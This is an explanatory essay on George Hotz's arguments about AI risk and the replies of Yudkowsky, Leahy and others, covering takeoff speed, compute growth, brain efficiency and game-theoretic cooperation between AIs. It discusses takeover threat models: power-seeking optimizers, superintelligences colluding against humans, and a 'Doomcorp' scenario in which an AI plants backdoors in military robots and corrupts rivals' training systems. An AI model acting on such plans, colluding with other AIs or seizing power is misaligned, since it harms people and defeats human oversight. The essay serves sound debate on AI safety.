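# Criticisms of George Hotz's arguments about AI risk, and his replies

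## What did George Hotz argue in 2023, and who answered him?

George Hotz is an American programmer and entrepreneur who became known as a teenager for breaking the software locks on Apple's iPhone. He later did the same to Sony's PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him for it. He founded comma.ai, which works on self-driving cars, and the tiny corp, which develops tinygrad, deliberately small software for running neural networks on almost any chip. In 2023 he also became a prominent opponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He accepts that AI could do harm, but he disputes that a single AI will suddenly overrun the world. He objects even more strongly to the remedy often proposed alongside that scenario, which is to leave the strongest AI to a few trusted parties.

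Hotz's best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s and wants the world to halt its development. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued against openness, though he had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built freely available language models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published notes on Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky and mostly took Yudkowsky's side.

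Hotz says he moved to Berkeley in 2014, walked into MIRI's office and announced that he had come to join the cult. He came away thinking that the group's members understood practical politics poorly, and nearly everything he said in 2023 reflects that complaint.

### The terms of the dispute

Superintelligence, or ASI, means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky expects somebody to build one before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. One route to ASI is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the next. If that loop ran fast enough, it would cause a hard takeoff, or "foom", a jump from roughly human ability to vast superiority within days or months.

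Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent AI would not necessarily be kind. He cites the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary ASI whose only goal is making paperclips, so it turns everything, including people, into them.

The other half of the dispute is about who should have AI. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models were the leading example in 2023. Hotz and the people he talked to usually called such models "open source", a term that strictly speaking covers more than the weights.

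### From the Fridman interview to the Yudkowsky debate

Hotz set out his position at length in episode 387 of Lex Fridman's podcast. In the podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, Fridman asks Hotz whether he agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely kill everyone, and Hotz answers, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason." A few minutes later he retracts much of this, saying that AI "kills everything we call society today" but that humanity survives because it is very hard to wipe out.

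The ending Hotz had in mind was wireheading, in which people give themselves up to machine-made pleasure, an endless video feed that nobody can look away from. Those who refused it would rebuild, probably with strong taboos against technology. He thought the AIs would probably die out, because he expected engineers to reach superintelligence long before they could build a machine that survives in nature and reproduces. Unlike a bird, he reasoned, a robot needs a chip factory to copy itself.

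Hotz then debated Leahy for ninety minutes on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast hosted by Tim Scarfe. He opened with a parable about "chicken man", the owner of a chicken farm, who rules the chickens because he is smarter than they are. He added that size is irrelevant, since cows are bigger than the man who owns them. Hotz did not mind living in a world full of superintelligences, but he objected to one in which a small group had a superintelligence and he had none, because that group could then rule him as the farmer rules the chickens.

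Leahy agreed that a small group with such power would be horrific, but he doubted it would come to that. He argued that unless researchers first solve hard technical problems, nobody will have a superintelligence working for them, and the machines will deal with one another and ignore people. He also thought Hotz was too pessimistic about politics. He said cooperation is a technology like any other, and people can invent better forms of it.

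Hotz then debated Yudkowsky live on Twitter and YouTube on August 15, 2023, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel had spent four hours proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why each was wrong. At the debate, Patel promised to "mostly stay out of the way", according to the transcript excerpt in Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023).

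Hotz had come prepared to argue against a "foom", a runaway increase in AI ability, within ten years. He said it was an extraordinary claim that an intelligence could go critical inside a server farm and then kill everyone with diamond nanobots (hypothetical molecule-sized machines), and he wanted extraordinary evidence for it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not depend on that speed, only on the gap in ability between machines and people eventually becoming large enough. Much of the last part of the debate was about whether superintelligent AIs would cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

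The next day Hotz, who blogs as geohot, posted his own account. He guessed at the crux, the question on which a different answer would change a person's conclusion. It was whether future AIs would look like formal systems, which one can prove things about, or like "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside present-day models. Hotz expected them to be inscrutable more or less forever, and he welcomed this because he thought AIs that cannot prove anything about each other would find it hard to form an alliance.

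### Hotz's case in five claims

Hotz never wrote his case out as a list. Put together from the two debates, the interview and the blog post, it comes to this:

1. There will be no hard takeoff. Hotz told Leahy that he could believe in a new algorithm ten times better than the old ones, but not in one a million times better, and that running companies had taught him how many years lie between a discovery and its use at scale. In the geohot post he expects the rise of thinking machines to be "slow and predictable", as the rise of the machines that replaced muscle was.

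2. AIs will compete with one another. Humans fight wars against other humans, Hotz said to Yudkowsky, so why should the next great conflict set all the machines on one side and all the people on the other? He expected AIs to have many different aims and to betray each other whenever betrayal paid.

3. Nobody can reliably align an AI that is smarter than its owner. A weaker intelligence, Hotz told Leahy, will never stand up to a stronger one, and nobody will keep the stronger one in a box. His own plan was to befriend such an AI, give it its freedom and "hope for the best".

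4. Wide distribution prevents domination. "There's no way you end up paper clipped if everybody has an AI," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He was counting on numbers here: if good people outnumber bad ones, then giving AI to everybody gives it to more good people than bad. He also imagined a personal AI that would filter out propaganda for its owner, much as an ad blocker filters out advertisements.

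5. Central control is the greater danger. Hotz disliked anarchy but would "always take anarchy over tyranny", because under anarchy a person has a chance. He said that he could respect the view that nobody should have powerful AI, as he could respect the view that nobody should have guns. The view he would not respect was that only trusted authorities should have it.

The third claim needs some care, since Hotz also told Leahy that alignment was not a hard problem, using "alignment" in a weaker sense. He argued that if you own the computer and run the software, the AI is on your side by default. Leahy asked whether he could make a Llama model with 65 billion parameters immune to jailbreaks, which are users' tricks for getting a model to break its own rules. Hotz said he could not, but that this was a question of whether others could exploit the system, not whose side it was on. The distinction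 is fair, and Leahy called it a good point, but it is less reassuring than Hotz seemed to think. If a stronger AI can trick a personal AI, the personal AI is a poor guard against the manipulation he feared most, even if it is loyal to its owner.

The fourth claim is similarly loose. Hotz told Fridman that companies could keep their weights as their product, though it would be "polite" of them to share their model designs and fundamental breakthroughs. He was angry that OpenAI gave safety as its reason for not disclosing even the size of GPT-4. But everybody can run an AI on their own machine only if everybody can get its weights, so his argument about domination requires more openness than he was willing to demand of any company.

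Hotz's business fit his political views and gave him a financial interest in them, though by his own account the views came first. He told Fridman that he had started the tiny corp to keep power over computing decentralized, and he was taking orders for a $15,000 computer that would run the largest downloadable language model from a household socket.

Hotz's argument for spreading AI widely also depends on a gradual takeoff, because wide distribution protects people only if no single AI gets far ahead of the rest. Hotz acknowledged this to Leahy, saying that a lone builder with a huge advantage would get all the power he wanted. Yudkowsky says his own argument works whether takeoff is sudden or slow.

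### What the two sides shared

Hotz began the debate with Yudkowsky by accepting that recursive self-improvement is possible and that the orthogonality thesis is true, two premises that many skeptics reject. Accepting orthogonality concedes less than it may seem to, because the thesis is about which goals a superintelligence could have, not which it will have.

Hotz had conceded more to Leahy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had called the idea of a machine rebelling against its creator "sci-fi B movie garbage" and said that if a program writes viruses, a human told it to. He started from a similar position with Leahy, arguing that people want power because they evolved through a long fight to the death, and that AI has no such history.

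Leahy answered with an analogy to chess. A player who wants only to win will still prefer a queen to a pawn, because a queen can do everything a pawn can and more. Power similarly helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursues its goal well enough will seek power even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Hotz accepted this, saying a little later, "I think power seeking is inevitable in an optimizer." He added that he did not expect it to emerge from GPT models but did expect people to build the kind of system in which it would. From then on, he argued that a power-seeking AI would fail because other AIs just as strong would block it. That position is much narrower than the one he had taken with Fridman, and it depends almost entirely on competition between AIs.

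Hotz and his critics were closer on politics than their reputations suggest. Hotz told Leahy that he agreed with Yudkowsky on everything up to nuking the data centers. He was exaggerating Yudkowsky's position, which, in an article for *Time*, was to accept air strikes on rogue data centers to enforce an international ban. When Hotz and Yudkowsky met, Yudkowsky confirmed that he would ask for an international center to control AI chips, and they agreed that such a body sounded terrifying. Yudkowsky still wanted it because he thinks the alternative is extinction.

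Hotz was open to some regulation. Leahy had proposed a temporary limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train a model. Hotz preferred to keep each organization's share of the world's computing power below 51 percent, and perhaps to no more than 20 percent. He borrowed the 51 percent figure from cryptocurrency, where whoever controls most of the computing power on a network can rewrite its records. Leahy called Hotz's limit sensible as long as everyone has equally good software, which he doubted.

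During his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz said several times that they had both dismissed foom. Yudkowsky corrected him each time, explaining that he still thought foom was possible and was saying only that his conclusion did not depend on it.

### Complaints about the debate

Mowshowitz thought that the first half of Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky went well, but that the second went badly once Hotz reached questions about cooperation that he hadn't had time to prepare for. He noticed that Hotz would repeatedly raise a challenge, get one of Yudkowsky's standard replies, and change the subject. Mowshowitz thought the reply was often good enough to justify moving on, but in a few places he didn't find it fully convincing and wished Hotz had pressed further.

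He was also not entirely happy with Yudkowsky's side. He thought Yudkowsky has stock answers and mostly knows when to use them, but regular listeners eventually hear them all, and a conversation with him gets interesting only once it moves past them. This criticism is harder to attribute to partisanship than the criticism of Hotz, because the critic largely shares Yudkowsky's fears.

In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2023) raised the more basic objection that the speakers never isolate what they disagree about, which he said of all debates of this type. He wanted them to find one disagreement, state their positions on it, listen to the rebuttal and decide whether the matter was settled before moving to the next. He thought they instead kept restating their positions in new forms.

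Miessler judged that Hotz had lost the debate with Yudkowsky, partly because he found it hard to say what Hotz's argument was. Miessler's best reconstruction was that people will have time to adjust and that there is no reason to expect AIs to form goals opposed to ours. The first part matches Hotz's position, but the second fits badly with what Hotz had already conceded to Leahy about power-seeking. The reconstruction also omits the fear of central control, which Hotz had put at the center of his opening statement against Leahy, so a careful viewer of the Yudkowsky debate could evidently miss the claim Hotz cared about most.

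Another viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thought the speakers passed over foom too quickly and that Yudkowsky was wrong to act as if there were no disagreement about it. The viewer agreed with Hotz that timing matters, but wrote that Hotz never addressed Yudkowsky's point that nobody can predict it, and argued as if an unknown date must be distant.

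## Does the case for AI doom depend on a sudden takeoff?

As Yudkowsky told Hotz, the case for doom does not depend on the speed of takeoff. Speed affects whether anyone could do something about the danger in time, but that is a separate question, and Hotz often conflated the two.

### The charge that Hotz attacked the wrong argument

Hotz treated the doom story as a series of steps, from a sudden takeoff ("foom") through AIs rewriting their own code to diamond nanobots, so that people are safe if any step fails. His critics' main complaint is that Yudkowsky's argument requires only an AI that is far more capable than people and does not care about them. When Hotz asked about AIs rewriting their own source code, Yudkowsky said he had stopped talking about it because listeners found it hard to believe and the argument worked without it. He said much the same about nanobots, though he did expect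 a real superintelligence to use them.

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument takes place, defended Hotz's approach. The commenter argued that AI would kill nearly everybody, rather than cause serious but containable harm, only if it had goals, kept them stable, improved itself rapidly and had the means to kill, so disproving any one of these conditions defeats the claim. Another commenter replied that only the means are essential, because people should worry about anything able to kill everyone, even if it gained that ability slowly.

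The reply is right about self-improvement, because chess programs got better gradually over decades, without rapid self-improvement, and still became permanently better than people. Hotz brought up Kasparov versus the World, a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov beat a huge crowd that voted on its moves over the internet. He thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of people could beat Stockfish 15, however long they practiced.

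But Yudkowsky's argument also gets vaguer as he drops steps from it, because "a large enough gap" is hard to test. He asked Hotz how big a gap would be fatal, and they never settled on a figure. Hotz granted that an intelligence billions of times smarter than humanity would mean trouble, so he accepts that some gap is enough.

### Would slow change leave time to respond?

Hotz replied that timing tells people when to shut AI down, and that time would let them solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said he had seen the people working on alignment and they were not going to solve it. Hotz then said that politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before they acted, and that they would be right to ask. This is his best point about timing, but it concerns how to respond to superintelligence rather than whether it is dangerous.

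Yudkowsky answered that dates are much harder to predict than endpoints. He expected AI to match people within his lifetime and would not be more precise. Hotz said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, but later said AIs might surpass people at every task within ten years, though fifty would not surprise him. To support his forecasting, he cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for a decade. When he cited it, driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

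Uncertainty about the date supports neither Hotz nor Yudkowsky. There may be plenty of time, and the case for halting now depends on how likely the early dates are. Hotz's argument, however, requires the change to stay slow to the end. At one point he suggested that an ASI would build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the sun, before it bothered with him. Patel asked why it wouldn't kill him afterwards, and Hotz said that this would be slow and a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth does not work like that. If machine computing power is a sixteenth of humanity's and keeps doubling, it will draw level after only four doublings. That gives sixteen years' warning if each doubling takes four years, but only three years' warning if each takes nine months.

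### Sixteen doublings

Hotz put numbers on his slow takeoff the day after the debate. In the geohot post he gives all the world's machines 2 zettaflops of computing power and all the world's people 160,000. A zettaflop is 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, so his figure for people amounts to 8 billion brains at 2×10¹⁶ operations a second each. The rest is short:

- 160,000 ÷ 2 = 80,000, which is about 2 multiplied by itself 16 times (16.3, to be exact).
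- At four years for each doubling, the machines draw level after about 65 years, in 2088.

He calculated the four-year doubling time from production. The world was making about 0.5 zettaflops a year, which adds another 2 in four years. But he also assumed that annual production would stay at the same percentage of the total, and compound growth of 25 percent a year doubles the total in 3.1 years. Correcting this alone reduces his 65 years to about 51.

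His starting point was reasonable. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated that Nvidia sold the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100 chips between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2024. That is about 3 zettaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training models. His growth rate was wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, doubling every ten months, and that the total for all the major chip designers has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months.

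The latest figures are a little lower. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and there are some signs of a further slowdown, but none are statistically significant. Because most of the world's AI chips are recent, their total computing power should soon grow at about the same rate as the computing power sold each quarter.

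Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* estimates the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026. One H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the measure used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the total is about 40 zettaflops. At Hotz's rate of one doubling every four years, it would have been about 3 zettaflops. In 16-bit arithmetic, the estimated total would be about 20 zettaflops, which is one doubling fewer.

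The table below starts from 40 zettaflops and varies the estimate of the brain's computing power. The two lower estimates come from a LessWrong commenter who thought the figure of 10¹⁶ Hotz used in the debate was ten to a hundred times too high. The last row uses an estimate a hundred times higher than the one in Hotz's post.

| Operations per second in one brain | All people, in zettaflops | Doublings left | Machines level, at 9 months each | Machines level, at 4 years each |
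|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 800 | 4.3 | 2029 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8,000 | 7.6 | 2032 | 2057 |
| 2×10¹⁶ (Hotz's post) | 160,000 | 12.0 | 2035 | 2074 |
| 2×10¹⁸ | 16,000,000 | 18.6 | 2040 | 2101 |

The date depends more on the assumed growth rate than on the assumed computing power of a brain. Even if a brain is a hundred times more powerful than Hotz assumes, the nine-month doubling time gives a date almost fifty years earlier than his.

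These dates assume that the trend can continue, and electricity makes that doubtful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centers in late 2025 at tens of gigawatts and finds that leading chips double their energy efficiency every 2.7 years. Reaching 160,000 zettaflops would take 4,000 times the computing power of March 2026. At that rate, chips would become ten times as efficient in nine years, so power would still have to grow 400-fold, to more than the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world generates on average. Hotz was probably right that physical limits will slow the machines down, but growth so far has been much faster than he assumed.

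Yudkowsky also does not treat equality in raw operations as the point at which to start worrying. In the debate, he accepted that people have far more total computing power than AI, but he called the comparison misleading because people combine their thinking so poorly. Hotz treats that as "a wash" in his post. Counting operations also understates what the chips can do. According to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), raw computing power grew 2.6 times, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

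### An economy that doubles every two years

Hotz then predicted that the economy would double every two years as machines took over the work, and called this "awesome". His figures don't support a two-year doubling. He had compared the machines' four-year doubling with the fastest doubling of the human population, about 35 years in the 1960s, and concluded that machines reproduce about ten times faster. He applied that factor of ten to the world economy, which doubles in about 23 years. But machines that double every four years grow less than six times as fast as the world economy. If output grew in line with computing power, it would also double every four years. For output to double every two years, the output from each unit of computing power would have to double every four years as well.

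If computing power doubles every nine months, as measured, the same reasoning implies that the economy will too. Hotz wrote that an economy doubling every day would be scary and one doubling every two years would not, but he did not say at what rate in between he would start to worry. Since his post, the machines' total computing power has grown at least tenfold, while the world economy has kept growing by a few percent a year. This is better evidence for a gradual takeoff than his calculation was.

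### How efficient is the brain?

Hotz also argued that brains are already close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. If so, machines cannot do vastly more thinking per watt than people do. In the debate, he put the brain about a factor of ten from the limit. Yudkowsky thought that figure was biologically implausible and put the gap at about a factor of a million. A LessWrong commenter estimated a factor of 10,000.

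The limit for erasing one bit is the Boltzmann constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3×10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7×10²¹ erasures a second at the limit. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and each erases one bit, it uses about 700,000 times the minimum energy, which is roughly Yudkowsky's six factors of ten.

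The weak point in Yudkowsky's estimate is the assumption that each operation erases only one bit. In ordinary digital hardware, multiplying two numbers takes hundreds or thousands of logic gates, most of which erase information. If each operation erases about 70 bits, the gap shrinks to the commenter's four factors of ten, and at a thousand bits it shrinks to just under three. Hotz's one factor of ten would require about 70,000 bits per operation, which is hard to justify. Nobody knows the right number for a neuron, so Yudkowsky's six factors of ten are better read as an upper estimate for a brain of this speed.

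The low end of Hotz's range for silicon, 10 to 10,000 times off the limit, is a problem for him. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI, so an H100-class chip uses a couple of hundred times more energy per operation than a brain performing 10¹⁶ operations per second. If whole chips were only ten times off the limit, the brain would have to be more efficient than the limit allows.

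Even if Hotz were right about the brain, the limit would apply to the energy needed for a given amount of thinking, not to the total amount. A brain is limited to 20 watts, while a one-gigawatt data center draws as much power as 50 million brains. The efficiency argument suggests that superintelligence would be expensive and would grow no faster than its power supply, but it doesn't rule out a large gap.

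### Nanobots and the robot company

Hotz pressed Yudkowsky for details of how everyone would die. He called nanobots a hard search problem, and Yudkowsky kept asking why, but they made no progress. Hotz argues the point more fully in the geohot post. He says everyone accepts that an ASI won't be able to crack AES keys, the secret numbers used in a standard form of encryption, so they should also accept that other searches will stay hard, including "one-shotting diamond nanobots", or getting them right on the first try.

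AES is a poor comparison because its designers made sure to leave a searcher no clues, and nobody designed chemistry that way. The two men had already argued over AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hotz said that it had learned from past data and had not worked anything out from first principles. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had needed no new experiments beyond that data. When Hotz called self-replication a pipe dream, Yudkowsky cited bacteria, which replicate themselves. None of this makes nanobots easy, and Hotz's doubt about the first try is reasonable, but Yudkowsky had already said that his argument did not need them.

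Hotz also said that it would be hard to kill everyone with a biological weapon. Yudkowsky agreed that killing literally everyone that way would be difficult, and he preferred not to explain how he would do it. When Hotz said that humanity had been through worse, Yudkowsky asked whether it had fended off any alien invasions.

Hotz has a fairer version of the demand, which the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil paraphrases in *On George Hotz's doomcorp idea*. Hotz supposes that a company called Doomcorp has excellent AI developers and the sole aim of ending the world. He grants that it can build an AI much more capable than GPT-4 and let the AI run the company, then asks how the world would end within twenty years.

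DaemonicSigil answers with a scenario in which a company called Doomcorp sells military robots that contain a hidden backdoor. Countries have to buy the robots or be unable to defend themselves. One day the AI sends a signal and the robots start killing people. DaemonicSigil expects Hotz to reply that there will be many robot companies with equally strong AIs, so the other robots would win. DaemonicSigil counters that a company's rivals can put backdoors in its products too, by paying its employees, hacking its systems or tampering with its suppliers. An AI could even corrupt the operating systems on which its competitors train their models, so that the new AIs serve it.

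This scenario gives Hotz what he asked for without relying on nanobots or foom. Its weakest step is the last, in which a single AI compromises all the others without any of them noticing. Without a large lead over its rivals, that AI would not obviously be better at breaking in than they would be at keeping it out.

### Boats, chips and a change of mind

Three years later Hotz was still arguing against a hard takeoff, but he relied less on calculations and more on his experience with hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (July 11, 2026), written as geohot, he attacked a scenario called AI 2040, asking of its picture of a data center in the ocean, "Did you consider the barnacles?" He wrote that he had believed in a hard takeoff until he started shipping a device about as complicated as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, or a chip warps in the oven. These problems are manageable,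 he argued, but human slowness is not usually why they take so long. A boat from China takes three weeks whoever is in charge, and a chip takes three months to make with people "barely in the loop". He concluded that there was "still no hard takeoff".

The chip supply chain partly supports Hotz's argument. According to Epoch AI, chip production grows only as fast as its slowest link, and nearly all AI chips pass through one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Yet despite these bottlenecks, new capacity doubles every nine months. The argument also covers only improvements that need new hardware, and better software can run the same day on existing chips.

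The next day, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026), Hotz mocked the idea that one day there will be a flash in the sky and everything will have changed. "I'll bet you everything I have that this doesn't happen," he wrote. The bet concerns only a sudden change. In the same post he said that he now got "some boost" from the models when programming, but that they were useful in the way find-and-replace is, and that software written wholly by AI was still "slop".

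Twenty weeks later he had changed his mind. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), posted on November 30, he says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to beat him at writing small blocks of code. He gave several models the first assignment of a programming course, and only Astra passed all the hidden tests, with code a third as long as its rivals'. Google's Gemini Neon is better than he is at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, and this is close to his company's main work. He also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 direct a group of other models in building a server, which performed better than any he could have written in a reasonable time.

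He had expected progress to level off because he thought mediocre data makes mediocre models. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he writes. Fable 5.2's record score on Epoch AI's capabilities index also suggests that progress has not leveled off. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the score is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

In the November post, Hotz also partly concedes the gap in the July one. He now describes what much better software could do with existing hardware as a "powder keg". He says he takes AI safety more seriously and is more scared of recursive self-improvement, and of the singleton (a single agent or group with lasting control over the world) that might result. He still thinks anyone is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, but "it's not 0". This is a large shift from dismissing foom as an extraordinary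 claim, though he has not said he now expects it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more careful case for gradual change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace at which it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Hotz's bottlenecks are boats and factories, while theirs are institutions, which people can reform. Both kinds slow the benefits of AI, but they are less of an obstacle to an AI that intends harm, since it would not need to wait for a trial or an approval.

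The most important bottleneck for a hard takeoff is AI research itself, where the evidence is mixed. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Edelman and Emberson report that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. That shows the researchers rely heavily on AI, but not how much it speeds up their research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Hotz's examples are all easy to check, with hidden tests to pass or a speed to beat. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That result dates from July 2026, before the release of the Astra and Fable models that impressed Hotz, and Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

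## Would rival AIs protect people by competing with one another?

Hotz expects superintelligences to betray each other whenever they would benefit, so he thinks they will fight among themselves and none will rule. In his view, people would survive because they are not the easiest target. When Yudkowsky explained why a superintelligence might want the atoms in Hotz's body, Hotz said he would fight back, with other people and AIs on his side, and that a superintelligence needing matter would start with something like Jupiter.

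Hotz had made much the same case to Leahy in terms of the balance of power. He said that he seeks power too but doesn't get it, because other people are always trying to stop him. Leahy replied that a Hotz who was a hundred times smarter would succeed. Hotz said this would be true only if nobody else was that much smarter too, since otherwise they would block him as they do now. He wasn't concerned about how much power there is as long as it stays roughly in balance.

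But only the AIs in that world would be a hundred times smarter, so the balance would hold among them, and people would depend on some of them choosing to help. Leahy doubted that any would. "By default, I wouldn't expect humans to be part of the equilibrium anymore," he said, adding that things did not go well for horses once people stopped using them for transport. Countries have kept a balance at a weaker party's expense before. In the eighteenth century, Austria, Prussia and Russia did so partly by dividing all of Poland among themselves.

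Leahy also thought human society was a poor guide to how such a balance would behave. He said most people pursue a goal for a few steps and then stop, and the few who keep going get remarkably far. He found it odd that Hotz hoped to stabilize an unstable world by adding more parties with more energy to fight with. Hotz answered that the world had become too stable, with only about two and a half truly sovereign countries. Earlier in the debate, he had said that nuclear weapons left the world incredibly unstable.

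### Planets, moons and suns

Yudkowsky replied to Hotz that strong AIs would cooperate with each other and not with people. He compared people to planets, some AIs to moons, which can help the planets, and other AIs to suns, which no number of moons and planets together can beat. If he is right, the AI on Hotz's own computer is a moon, and everyone having one would do little to protect people from the suns.

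Yudkowsky expected rival AIs to cooperate because war is wasteful. Suppose two evenly matched AIs are competing for 100 units of a resource, and war would destroy 20. Each would get 50 units by splitting the resource, but could expect only 40 from fighting. Yudkowsky said that sufficiently smart agents would never fight unless the fight ended in extermination, because otherwise they would coordinate to avoid it. He also thought an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would move against humans early, since humans can build other ASIs. AIs that had already struck a bargain would have the same motive, because a new ASI could upset the bargain.

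Hotz called this a science-fiction plot, but his own account of human cooperation supports it. He had told Leahy that people only really team up to exploit somebody else, and gave the founding of America as an example. AIs that teamed up for the same reason would need somebody to exploit, and people would be the obvious choice.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Splitting the resource works only if both sides keep to the deal. Hotz thinks neither would, and he described the problem as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, which is played once, each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

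| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. They end up with 1 each, though they would have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

In their debate, Hotz told Yudkowsky that the crux of their disagreement was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate with one another. Yudkowsky replied that they would have every reason to look for a way and would be smart enough to find one. In his geohot post the next day, Hotz wrote that he was "99% sure" that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, cannot reach mutual cooperation.

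### Cooperation by proof

Yudkowsky had already helped find a solution for a special case, in which programs read each other's source code before they play. He co-wrote the paper on it, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014). The crude way for such programs to cooperate is to do so only with exact copies of themselves. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls this kind of program IsMeBot and points out that it is fragile, because if somebody adds a comment to one copy's code, the other copy will defect against it. Barasz and colleagues write that a world of such programs would be close to all-out war between incompatible cliques, which is roughly what Hotz predicts.

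Their alternative is a family of programs called modal agents, after the branch of logic that deals with what a formal system can prove. The simplest, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem keeps two FairBots from getting stuck waiting on each other. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

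1. Suppose P had a proof. Then there would be a proof that the second FairBot cooperates. The first FairBot would find it and cooperate.
2. The second FairBot would cooperate for the same reason, so P would be true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself. It can therefore prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

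The two programs don't need identical code. If its formal system proves only true statements, a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

The same paper also describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. This should worry Hotz, who planned to treat his own superintelligence as a friend whatever it did.

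FairBot as described has unlimited time to search, and Hotz's objection was about systems with time limits. Critch deals with this by limiting the length of the proofs each program looks for. But a proof about what the other program will find within its limit might be too long to fit within the first program's limit. Critch proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which shows that the proof fits and the programs cooperate once the limit is high enough.

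A finite search can still take too long to finish. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 300 bits, far more than any computer could check one at a time, and a 300-bit proof is very short. But nobody found the four steps above by trying every string, and a programmer who knows the argument can write a program that tries that proof first.

### Could real AIs do this?

Hotz knew about this research and gave three replies to it in the geohot post. One is that the problem is "clearly not solvable for programs in general". He is right, because no procedure can predict what every possible program will do, but FairBot doesn't have to. It defects whenever it can't predict what the other program will do, so anyone who wants its cooperation has a reason to write code that it can analyze. Similarly, programmers can easily write a program that obviously stops, even though no test can identify every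 program that runs forever.

His second reply is that practical AI agents could not prove such things about each other. This objection is much stronger if superintelligences are enormous neural networks, as Hotz expects. Yudkowsky did not accept that they would stay that way. He thought the most likely outcome was that systems like today's language models would become able to rewrite themselves.

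A LessWrong commenter suggested a way around the problem that works even if Hotz is right about the networks. The AIs don't have to understand each other, because each can submit a short, readable program to negotiate for it, and those programs can read one another. Companies could do the same with formal bylaws. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study such institutions and find that some designs cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect. They also warn that the outcomes of even single games are still poorly understood, so it would be rash to assume that AIs could set this up on their first attempt.

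A negotiating program can use simulation instead of proof. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, one of the programs discussed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. This chance of cooperating outright prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

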